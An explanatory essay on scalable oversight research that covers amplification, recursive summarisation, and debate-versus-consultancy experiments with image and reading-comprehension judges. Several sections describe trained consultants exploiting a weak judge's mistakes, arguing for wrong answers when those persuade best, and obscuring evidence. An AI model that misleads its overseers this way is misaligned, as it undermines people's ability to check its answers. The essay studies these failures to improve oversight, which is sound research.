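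### People splitting questions and arguments

Ought (2018) described two web apps meant to find out what people could do. In Mosaic, participants split questions recursively, roughly as H does. Ought dropped that structure in Relay to see what strategies people came up with.

Passing work between people was itself hard. In a relay experiment on mathematical programming problems, one participant several times spent a whole ten-minute turn reading what others had already tried. This participant made the most progress when the notes included an obvious next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the discussion of *solving math problems by relay*, an observer reported learning a lot about designing software for this kind of work, but said there was not much to conclude about "the larger scientific question".

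Ought also studied whether people could split up the checking of an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to say what a critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters. Experts who have read the whole review help the judge.

Ought (2020) reported an experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. The judges had not read the review, and each assessed a step without seeing the rest of the argument. For example, a judge might decide whether two quotations supported a subclaim. A claim passed only if every step in its argument did.

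Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had subclaims as well. With subclaims, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the judgments, and separately for each kind of argument. Judges who saw only the claim were in effect guessing, but the best cut-offs still gave them 55% accuracy. With a more ordinary rule, which accepted a step if the 25th-percentile judgment was above 50%, accuracy on the longest arguments fell to 59%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought said its results did not show whether adding subclaims made a significant difference.

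Ought's account of the failures is more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the critic was describing immature adults. Evidence of their real ages was scattered through the review, so the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation. Answering the question required the whole context at once, even though the text was only about 5,000 characters long.

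Another argument claimed that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the critic was glad it was spreading. But the critic was pleased about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges missed the gap, and no quotation could reveal it. In Shin and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of combination, since the conclusion would not follow even if every subclaim were true.

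The experiment replaced the program used in 2018 with people, and the puzzles with real text. It tested splitting but not the training loop, because no model learned anything. The test also favored splitting, since the experts who wrote the arguments had read the whole review and knew the answer. Evans shared the results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, where Wei Dai later commented that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive". Ought stopped this line of work at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

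A clear failure would not have been conclusive either. Ought's longest arguments had about four steps on average, while amplification is meant to imitate an enormous tree of subquestions, which may make some things possible that can't be done in four steps.

### Summarising books from summaries of their parts

OpenAI returned to the problem with a real task and a much larger model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. They described the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition.

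A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. The program also showed the model its summaries of earlier parts for context.

At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to score well on the reward model. This removed one simplification of the 2018 experiments, in which X learned only by imitation. Supervising the smaller tasks also saved a lot of human time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of those tasks.

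For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 on just over 15%. OpenAI described a 6 as similar to the average score for human-written summaries. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human-written ones.

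During training, by contrast, people judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so people could not see mistakes made further down. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model wrote that he had proposed marriage. A person at the next level would see only the summary that mentioned a proposal, and would have no reason to mark down a new summary that repeated the mistake.

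Errors built up in this way, and summaries of whole books got lower ratings than any of the smaller tasks. Training at every level was no better than training on the opening passages and a single summary of them, and the last model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues were not sure why. One possible reason was that people agreed less about which summary was better when they were working from incoherent summaries, which made the training signal worse at higher levels. However, a model trained only on the opening part of each book could apply the same skill at every level, up to the full summary.

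The fixed split also lost information that was spread across passages. A detail in chapter two of a mystery may not matter until chapter thirty, and resentment between two characters may build through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary. A person might split the task better by asking how the parts affect each other. OpenAI's 2018 network-security example included a subtask like this, which was to consider how attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers might interact. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of splitting might fix some of these problems, but perhaps not the scattered hints.

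The book project tested part of the training loop on real text with human feedback. A program divided the text, so the project did not test whether people or models can find a good decomposition. It also left out the step in which X learns to answer the main question directly, since Wu and colleagues never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one step. They could not compare the method with a single direct answer because GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

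### Language models trained on assembled answers

The experiments by Shin and colleagues are much closer to the 2018 loop. A language model answers the subquestions, a fixed procedure assembles a final answer, and the model learns to produce that answer directly. The improved model then answers the subquestions of harder questions.

One task was to answer questions such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. This takes two steps: identifying the person as George III, then finding the year he died. The models first learned from correct answers to single-step questions. They then trained on answers they had assembled themselves to questions with two, three and four steps, one length per round. In the final test, they answered from the source passages without any subquestions.

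All three models tested improved, while models trained on their own direct answers made little progress. Accuracy on four-step questions rose even during the rounds that used only two and three steps. The models improved even though many of the training answers were wrong. In the first round, only 45% of the assembled answers were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest, and most of the errors arose at the final step. For the smallest model, twice the error rate is more than 100%, so the theorem could not have guaranteed any improvement. The result is fairly good evidence that a split needs to help only a little.

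Other tests showed limits, including a maze task in which models learned to find routes through up to 13 connected rooms from their own routes through smaller mazes. A model that solved single rooms 99.4% of the time ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on the larger mazes, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. The 2018 experiments could not have shown this dependence on initial accuracy, because their simplest answers came from perfect look-ups.

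One addition task used a flawed rule for splitting up questions. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule adds 11 to 22 and 60 to 45, then writes the results, 33 and 105, side by side. Both subanswers are correct, but the assembled answer is 33105 instead of 3405 because the rule ignores the carry. Models trained on such answers improved at first and then got worse. When the researchers removed the questions on which the rule fails, the models improved steadily and learned to handle the missing cases. The researchers could remove those questions only because they knew exactly when the rule fails, which a city official splitting up a transit decision would not know.

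Models can have gaps in their abilities even when their training answers are correct. In a task that required joining computer commands into sequences, the models learned every command separately but practised combining only some of them. They got 88% of new sequences right when every command in them had appeared in the practised combinations, and 46% when none had. This supports the 2018 warning that the training questions have to cover the subquestions that will come up.

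These experiments test the training loop under more realistic conditions than in 2018, with fallible subanswers and real text. They do not test splitting questions into subquestions, because the researchers supplied the rules, and the dataset supplied the subquestions for questions like the one about George III. Shin and colleagues list how to find and check such splits as an open problem.

### Whether splitting beats a single answer

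Several recent studies had language models split tasks without training on the results. They test splitting alone, and how useful it looks depends on the alternative. *Select-Then-Decompose* is a good example. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.13% | 106 |
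| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 93.17% | 396 |
| Separate planning and solving of subtasks | 92.34% | 2,443 |

Splitting the question worked far better than answering immediately, but no better than a single reasoned answer, and it took about six times as much computation as the reasoned answer. In 2018, X answered immediately, so almost any sensible split could improve on its answers. A model that reasons step by step already does some of the splitting, and H's split would have to improve on that. School mathematics may be too easy to show the benefit, though, since a single reasoned answer is already right more than nine times in ten.

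Splitting may help more on longer tasks. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone, and put up to 20 of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell, much more for some models than for others. Giving each part of a large task to a separate copy of the model would avoid this overload.

Using separate copies also creates more places for errors. If a task has a million steps and the model makes one mistake per million on average, it has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that small steps are still worthwhile because each one is easy to check and correct. Its method also discards answers whose form suggests a higher risk of error, especially errors that several copies might share. This is a practical way to deal with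 correlated mistakes, at least for a task whose steps are known in advance.

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) measures separately how often a model correctly splits a problem, solves the smallest pieces, and merges the results, which helps show which stage fails. The task is joining letters, where each stage has a right answer. The same measurement would be much harder for a transit decision, because few people could agree on the right way to split it.

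Some tasks may have a part that can't be split. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), splitting made four tasks so simple that scores hardly depended on the size of the model. The exception was naming an unlabelled shape from its description, where scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for two of the most capable. Naming the shapes is also the job of the person who sets up the system. The setting is narrow, and the scores move in steps of about 11 points, which suggests very few test items. Still, the result fits the sceptics' worry that splitting makes the routine work easier but leaves the judgement to whoever designed the split.

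### What would settle the point

A decisive experiment would let people or models choose the splits and use the training loop that Shin and colleagues used, with no correct answers supplied during training. Readers who had no part in the training would score the results, as Wu and colleagues did. Summarising books would still be a suitable task, now that some models can take in a whole novel. People or models would choose what to ask about each book, and a single model would learn from the assembled summaries.

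The experiment would need to compare the results with the same model's best single answer, given about as much computation, and with the same training loop using splits written by experts who know the book well. If the model kept improving over several rounds and overtook its best single answer, including on books where the important clues are scattered, that would be evidence that amplification works without a supplied decomposition. If it improved only with the experts' splits, the problem would be finding the split. The model would be learning to repeat its own mistakes if ratings from people who saw only the assembled summaries kept rising while the independent readers' ratings did not.

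## Whether the opposing debater caused the gain in the digit debate

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with a random choice of pixels. With six pixels, accuracy was 59.4% for random choice and 88.9% for debate. In debate, the players choosing the pixels can see the whole image and are trying to beat each other. If the gain came from choosing pixels with the whole image in view, one agent choosing all the pixels might have done just as well.

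The 2018 case for debate rests on the second difference, because in the complexity analogy the opponent lets the judge answer questions beyond NP. A gain from well-chosen pixels alone would mean only that good evidence helps a weak judge, which few people would have doubted.

### Consultancy as a comparison

Consultancy can separate the two explanations, because it keeps the informed agent and removes the opponent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy as a single AI trying to convince a judge that asks questions. In the digit game, the consultant would name a digit and reveal all the pixels itself, and the judge would ask no questions.

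An honest consultant would probably do better than an honest debater, because a lying opponent chooses half the pixels in a debate. But we can't assume the consultant is honest. If it is trained on the judge's verdicts, it learns to get high scores. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the best pixels for a 4 make the judge 97% sure. If some odd combination of pixels makes the judge 99% sure of a 9, the consultant will claim a 9.

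The forum post *Open consultancy* compares two ways to run consultancy. In the usual one, experimenters assign the consultant a random answer to defend. With two possible answers, the consultant defends the wrong one about half the time, so the experiment measures how well the judge spots a bad case. The post argues for letting the consultant choose, provided that training makes it as convincing as possible. The experiment then measures whether the truth is the easiest thing to argue for. This is closer to how a developer would use such a system, since nobody would ask it to defend an answer picked at random.

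Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of consultancy. *When does debate help a weak judge* explains in its discussion that a one-sided case can make judges more likely to agree with whoever proposed the answer. The paper therefore uses a score that accounts for correct and incorrect verdicts separately.

### The AI Safety Camp replication

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, rebuilt the digit game and varied its length and the strength of the players. The results give some indirect evidence about what the opponent contributes, although the team did not include a consultant.

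The team's results closely resembled those from 2018. Because the team had limited computing power, it based the main comparison on 100 images instead of 10,000. With so few images, chance can easily move a win rate near 89% by six points in either direction. The replication therefore confirms that honesty has a large advantage in this game, but it doesn't confirm the exact figures. The honest player won more often when the players could reveal more pixels, up to ten in the longest version.

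The team also varied the number of rollouts per move from none (random play) to 100,000. Moving second was a huge advantage for weak players, but most of that advantage disappeared when the players were strong. The team concluded that being able to react to the other player was not decisive. It suggested that the second player does better mainly because choosing later in the game leaves fewer moves to search.

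If this is right, the back-and-forth between the debaters matters less in the digit game than the 2018 figures suggest. However, moving second still helped the 2018 players a great deal at 10,000 rollouts per move, at least when the liar did not have to name a digit. The replication tested 10,000 rollouts per move on only 100 images, so it is hard to say how much search it takes for the advantage of moving second to fade.

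The honest player won somewhat less often on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The team thought this was mostly because clothes fill more of the picture than handwritten digits do, which gives the players many more moves to search.

#### Win rates and the choice of answer

The team pointed out that the honest player's win rate is not quite what matters when agents choose their own answers. The correct answer might beat 99.9% of the alternatives and still lose to one wrong answer, which the agents would then learn to give. Conversely, the correct answer might win only 51% of its debates while every wrong answer wins even fewer.

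Irving and colleagues avoided the first problem by requiring the honest player to beat all nine lies, but this scoring may be too strict in other cases. If a 9 beats the true 4 but loses to an 8, and the 8 loses to the 4, every answer loses to another, and well-trained agents would switch between the three. The team proposed measuring how often agents would pick the correct answer in equilibrium, when neither could gain by changing its strategy, but lacked the computing power to do this properly.

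#### A classifier trained on debate results

The AI Safety Camp team also used debate results to train a classifier, which the 2018 experiment did not do. A neural network took a whole image as input and proposed a digit, and two tree-search players then debated the proposal in front of a six-pixel judge. If the proposal won, the team trained the network to give that answer more often. The network was never trained on true labels, although the judge was.

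Training was stable, and the network's accuracy became significantly higher than the honest player's win rate in the debates it learned from. The team thought some of the errors had probably cancelled out. For example, if the judge correctly reads a certain style of 4 six times in ten and divides its mistakes among several other digits, a network that sees many such 4s will mostly learn to call them 4s.

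The players in the digit debate used only 100 rollouts per move, and at that strength their debates worked about as well as debates between random players. The experiment shows that a network can learn from a weak judge's verdicts, but it gives little reason to think that skilled opponents were needed.

### Four cells out of thirty-six

A study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 added a consultant to the image game. The researchers shrank each image and divided it into 36 square cells, and the judge saw four of them. A computer can try all 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so against a fixed judge the agents could play perfectly instead of sampling continuations as the 2018 agents did.

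The researchers used three image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They also made a "whitened" version of each, adjusting the images so that every category has the same average picture and the same simple relationships between pixels. A classifier that only adds up pixel values can then do no better than guessing, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

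In consultancy, the agent searches for the combination of category and four cells that the judge scores highest. In debate, the first agent names a category and each agent reveals two cells, either both in a single turn or one at a time in alternating turns. In the games against a fixed judge, the second agent only tries to lower the judge's score for the first agent's category, without defending a category of its own.

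Nobody assigned the roles of honest player and liar. The first agent chose whichever category it could defend best, true or false. The researchers then measured two things:

- **Selection accuracy** is how often the category the first agent names is correct.
- **Judge accuracy** is how often the judge's own top guess is correct after seeing the cells.

"AI safety via debate" treated selection accuracy as the main result because people would use the trained agent's answer, regardless of what the judge had believed during training.

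On MNIST, the judge recognised 60.6% of digits from four random cells, which left plenty of room for improvement. It reached 99.2% when an agent chose the four cells most favourable to the answer of a classifier that saw the whole image. Four cells can therefore be enough if they are chosen to help the judge answer correctly.

### Results with a frozen judge

Like the 2018 judge, the frozen judge learned from random evidence and then stayed fixed while the agents played against it. The table gives judge accuracy for a single random set of cells, and its last three columns give selection accuracy with full-strength agents and four-turn debates. Two-turn debates scored within 0.4 points of these.

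| Images | One random set of cells | Average over all sets | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

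Debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, by between 4.8 and 22.9 points. On ordinary MNIST, the consultant alone accounted for about 30 of the 35 points that separate debate from random cells. Ordinary MNIST is the closest match to the 2018 experiment, so this result suggests that much of the original gain did not need an opponent. On the other five sets, more than half of the gain appeared only with an opponent. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, consultancy was less accurate than judging from random cells.

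Debate's two largest advantages over consultancy, both above 20 points, came from whitened images. On the three ordinary sets, its advantage was between 4.8 and 7.0 points. The whitened images are also rather artificial, because the researchers used the correct labels to adjust each category separately. This may leave a trace of the category in the image, which could explain why a classifier that saw whole images scored 97.0% on whitened Fashion-MNIST and 90.5% on the ordinary version.

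The column of averages is harder for supporters of debate to explain. The researchers gave the judge every possible set of four cells from an image, averaged its scores, and took the category with the highest average. This involved no argument or selection of evidence, yet it was 93.5% accurate on MNIST, because the judge's mistakes on different sets of cells tend to cancel out, as they probably did for the AI Safety Camp classifier. At full strength, debate beat this average on three of the six image datasets and did worse on the other three.

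### Quantilizing: limiting how hard an agent optimises

The researchers then varied the agents' strength using quantilizing, which Taylor proposed in 2016 to get some of the benefit of optimisation with less of the risk. A maximising agent always takes the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer ranks a set of options that people consider reasonably safe by score, then picks at random from the best ones, such as the top tenth.

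Suppose six of the 58,905 sets of cells would badly mislead the judge and also get the highest scores. An agent that maximises the score will always choose one of them. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth chooses among about 5,890 sets, so it picks a misleading one about once in a thousand games. More generally, an agent that picks at random from the top share q of its options is at most 1/q times as likely to pick a particular option as an agent that picks at random from all of them.

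In the study, a quantilizing consultant named the category with the best average over its top-ranked sets of cells, then showed the judge one of those sets at random. A quantilizing debater picked each cell at random from its best moves. The researchers did not randomise the choice of category, because a weak agent would then have named digits by chance. At the weakest setting, where any set of cells was equally likely, both methods named the category with the highest average score over all sets. Consultancy and debate therefore started from the same point, shown in the table's column of averages.

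As the consultant became stronger, its selection accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 points on ordinary MNIST and 22.8 on whitened MNIST. It fell because the consultant found more of the unusual sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong category. Accuracy under debate stayed close to its starting level.

Under consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy on five of the six sets of images rose for most of the range and then fell. A moderately strong consultant showed the judge more informative cells, while the strongest ones exploited the judge's mistakes. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, with the judge's score as the proxy.

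A fairer comparison uses the agent strength that works best for each method and keeps both debaters equally strong. Debate then had higher selection accuracy than consultancy on all six sets of images, but only by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Compared with the average over all sets of cells, debate gained at most 2.9 points, on whitened Fashion-MNIST, and less than one point on four of the six image sets. Consultancy had higher judge accuracy on four of the six, partly because half the cells in a debate come from an agent trying to make the judge doubt the answer.

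Finding the best strength for a consultant requires the correct answers, though, which developers would not have in real use. Debate needed much less tuning. If developers cannot tell when an agent has become strong enough to exploit its judge, a method whose score stays steady as the agent improves is useful, even if its best score is no higher than the consultant's.

When the opponent was stronger than the first agent, the first agent named the correct category slightly more often on nearly all the images. But the evidence became harder for the judge to interpret, so the judge's guesses were less accurate.

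### Results with a trained judge

The frozen judge had been trained on random cells, and its training did not account for agents choosing them. The theory behind debate assumes a judge who understands the game and is limited only by computing power. To get closer to this, the researchers trained new judges on the evidence that the games produced. For each image, the agents searched for their best play against the current judge, the judge saw the resulting cells, and training moved its answer towards the correct one. Each update slightly changed the judge that the agents faced next.

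Irving and colleagues had rejected this kind of joint training as "particularly bad as a test of debate", because it uses correct answers during the game. The 2026 researchers accepted that it was not a realistic way to run debate, but they wanted to know whether an opponent helps because of the structure of the argument, or only because the judge has flaws that an agent can exploit. A judge with most of its flaws trained away helps to distinguish these two explanations.

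The agents could not try every play because the judge changed at every step. Each method could test 1,296 plays per image. The consultant tried that many random sets of cells. In the shorter debate, the first agent considered 36 pairs of cells and the second considered 36 replies to each. In the longer debate, the agents considered six cells on each of the four turns, which also gives 1,296 plays.

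In one version, the judge also saw which category the first agent had named. The researchers tried three rules for the opponent, and selection accuracy came out as follows:

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Two-turn debate, opponent names no category | 93.4% | 75.4% |
| Two-turn debate, opponent names a category at the start | 94.0% | 76.2% |
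| Two-turn debate, opponent names a category at the end | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| Four-turn debate, best of the three rules | 88.9% | 67.5% |

The advantage of debate had almost disappeared. Consultancy was slightly ahead of the best debate on MNIST and slightly behind it on whitened Fashion-MNIST. The judges had mostly learned to believe the first agent, and judge accuracy was nearly identical to selection accuracy in every version. Because training penalised the judges for believing false claims, they still learned to doubt a claim when the cells suggested it was false, so the agent usually did best by naming the correct digit. If the judges had believed every claim equally, the agent could have named any digit.

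The researchers also tested whether it mattered which agent had revealed each cell. They trained comparison judges on the same kind of debate evidence in a random order, which hid who had chosen what. This made little difference when the judge could see the first agent's claim. When the judge could see only the cells and the opponent named no category, hiding who had chosen what lowered accuracy in the two-turn debate from 92.3% to 87.0%. So the judge could use the adversarial structure, but even with it, the judge was less accurate than one trained on consultancy, which reached 95.8%.

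Longer debates made the results worse, although in the complexity analogy more turns should let a judge settle harder problems. The researchers had no clear explanation. Limited search may be part of the reason, since a debater that considers only six cells per turn can easily miss the best reply. With a frozen judge and perfect play, four turns were about as good as two.

#### Two ways the training went wrong

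If the opponent had to name a digit at the start, it often chose the same one as the first debater. When they chose the same digit, neither could gain by revealing useful pixels, because the payoff was zero whatever the judge decided. When the judge could see only the revealed pixels, its accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% it could get from random pixels. The first debater still named the right digit about nine times in ten.

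The 2018 game avoided this by forcing one player to lie. The 2026 researchers suggested a way to avoid it without assigning roles, which is to let the opponent wait to name its answer until all the evidence has been revealed. This restored judge accuracy in the two-turn game to 87.8%.

In another version, the researchers trained judges to say only whether the first agent's claim was correct. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, for ten of the thirteen judges, even though the judges seemed to be improving on the measure they were trained on. A likely explanation is that a judge can score well by rejecting everything an agent says, as long as the agent keeps giving wrong answers. The agent then has no reason to start giving right ones.

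### What the opponent seems to do

The researchers concluded that, in their images, the opponent mainly stops the first agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes. They saw little sign that it helps the judge solve harder problems. Suppose, for example, that one particular combination of four cells makes the judge certain that a 4 is a 9. A consultant can show all four, but a debater can show only two of them, and the opponent will not supply the others. The debater therefore does better with an answer that holds up whatever the opponent shows, which is usually the true answer.

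Two results support this reading. Averaging over random cells, which also keeps an agent away from unusual combinations, did nearly as well as debate. The opponent also stopped helping once training had removed most of the judge's exploitable mistakes.

How much this restraint matters in practice depends on whether people are more like the frozen judge or the trained one. People can't be trained on the answers to questions that nobody can answer, so in this respect they resemble the frozen judge, and the 4.8 to 22.9 points are the relevant result. However, people know that debaters are trying to persuade them and can practise on questions with known answers, which makes them somewhat like the trained judge. Experiments with language models provide some evidence that the difference matters outside images. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play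 Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as consultants learned to persuade.

Averaging is also unlikely to work as well on other tasks. A few random cells from a picture of a digit usually contain part of the digit. The researchers pointed out that a few random lines from a book will rarely help to answer a specific question about it, and that the average opinion of people who had read different random lines might be wrong. In such cases, debate could have a larger advantage over averaging than it did here. The study does not test this, because random evidence was informative in all six sets of images.

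### How far the image study reaches

An earlier post on a research agenda had reported more encouraging results from almost the same game. According to its summary, debate on MNIST reached about 95% of "gold" accuracy, the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image, while consultancy reached about 90%. The two posts seem to share an author, judging by the accounts that host their code.

The figures hardly conflict. The earlier results were 95.0% for four-turn debate and 89.8% for consultancy, with gold at 99.1%, so 95% was debate's accuracy and not strictly its share of gold. The later study found 95.3% and 90.4% with a frozen judge, and training a new judge could easily account for such small differences. The earlier post had treated the five-point gap as validation of the basic approach. That interpretation changed because the later study added two comparisons, which showed that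 averaging over random cells already gave 93.5% and that consultancy caught up when the judge could learn.

The later study is a forum post and apparently was not formally peer reviewed, but the researchers published their code, saved results and trained judges. The judges were small networks, and a larger one might make better use of an opponent. Some differences are also too small to mean much. In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, for example, debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the researchers did not consider statistically significant.

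Equal search budgets did not make the agents play equally well either. The 1,296 attempts covered 2.2% of the consultant's options but less than 0.4% of the possible two-turn debates. This may have favoured consultancy, because more search helped the consultant when its judge was trained. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, increasing the number of sets the consultant could try from 324 to 1,296 raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%. With a frozen judge, however, stronger consultants had been less accurate.

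The agents also had no way to argue. The researchers tried adding a minimal form of argument by letting them attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell, with no meaning fixed in advance. The agents mostly used these signals to repeat the first agent's claim, which the judge could already see, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers suspect that arguments help most when a judge has the evidence but lacks the computing power to interpret it. The judge in this experiment mainly lacked evidence, because it saw only four cells.

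The remaining difference from the 2018 experiment is that its judge saw pixels rather than cells. Four cells cover a ninth of the image, far more than the four or six pixels the original judge saw. A consultant might find it easier to mislead a judge who sees so little, and the opponent might then account for more of the gain than it did with cells. Running a consultant in the original game would test this directly.

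## Whether hidden information can stand in for greater ability

In 2018 Irving and colleagues had no agents that could out-argue a person, so the players' only advantage over the judge in the digit game was that they knew more. The results are evidence about more capable agents only if knowing more is a fair substitute for thinking better.

A judge can lack a fact, or can have all the facts but be unable to follow the reasoning. A judge who has not seen a photograph needs to see the relevant part of it, but rereading a page helps little if the judge has already read a whole proof without understanding it.

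The debate paper includes an example of a judge who lacks only ability. A beginner looking at a Go board sees every stone but cannot tell whether a move by the program AlphaZero is good. If a second copy of AlphaZero plays against the first until the game ends, the beginner only has to count the score. This works because the rules of Go guarantee an ending that a beginner can check, whereas most arguments have no such guarantee.

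Because of this difference, the 2026 image study tentatively suggested that arguments mainly help a judge with limited computing power. A judge with unlimited computing power that saw only four cells could work out every argument about them for itself, so the agents could help only by choosing which cells to reveal. If this is right, pixel games leave out the cases in which arguments matter most.

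One argument for the substitution is that many real questions involve material the judge hasn't seen. For example, nobody has time to read a million lines of code, and debate is supposed to help with such questions too. Hiding material from the judge tests that use of debate fairly directly. It is less clear whether the results also apply to a judge who has read everything.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

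Researchers at New York University adapted the 2018 design to language tasks. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one, in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations from the story. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could search the story, so it was only partly hidden. On the largest group of questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they also saw the quotations and arguments.

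This experiment is quite close to the digit game because the quotations came from both sides, with two opponents choosing evidence for a judge who could not take in the whole text. The evidence helped. The arguments, which the digit game did not have, added nothing. About a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they mistrusted the arguments, and some had stopped reading them.

One possible reason was that the writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments and giving judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

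In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judge. Their debaters were mostly students from the university's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. These quotations served the same purpose as the revealed pixels, because a debater could choose them but not fake them. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. In consultancy, the expert's answer was wrong half the time.

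Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in consultancy to consultants obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent with access to the story could have quoted. In 46% of the mistakes in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. The researchers expected greater skill to reduce these omissions in debate but to make consultants better at obscuring evidence. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, they found no difference between the two methods, perhaps because the model was not yet good enough at deceiving or arguing.

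This is a much better result for debate than Parrish and colleagues got, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, so their experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the debaters' arguments and how much from the quotations.

They also noted that an unlimited debate would eventually reveal the entire story and remove the judge's disadvantage, so they took points off the judge's score for every extra round. No number of rounds would remove the disadvantage of a judge who could not understand the story.

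Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between language models, also on QuALITY and with the text hidden from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites both this study and that of Michael and colleagues as finding that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### What happens when the judge can see everything

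Kenton and colleagues tested more directly whether hidden information can stand in for greater ability. They had weaker language models judge stronger ones on two kinds of task. Some tasks asked about a text the judge could not see. Others covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and in these the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. They also compared debate with a judge who answered the question alone. Debate did better when a text was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text. A sceptic would expect this pattern if debate helped in the earlier experiments mainly by supplying missing evidence.

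The pattern partly reflects how hard it is for the judge to answer alone in each case. A judge who has not read the story can only guess. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out 45% to 55% confident in each answer. Almost any informed help would improve on that. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes this criticism of earlier debate experiments.

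They argue that consultancy with randomly assigned answers is also easy to beat, because a debate judge always hears both sides, while a consultancy judge hears only the wrong side half the time. A judge can also be accurate without supervising the AI at all. If an AI chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it, the judge would score very well on easy questions, because current models usually answer those correctly.

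Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much better an agent does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(belief in the true answer when the agent argues for it) − log(belief in the false answer when the agent argues for that)

If an honest agent convinces the judge to a probability of 0.8 and a lying one to 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. A negative difference would mean that the lying agent was more convincing. In a debate where both sides speak at once, this measure is equivalent to scoring the judge's accuracy, but in consultancy the two can differ.

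By this standard, the digit experiment used a fairly good measure. Irving and colleagues counted how often the honest player beat the liar, which also shows whether honesty is the better strategy. They did not rely on agents that were already honest. The criticism applies more to later experiments that compared judge accuracy under debate and consultancy.

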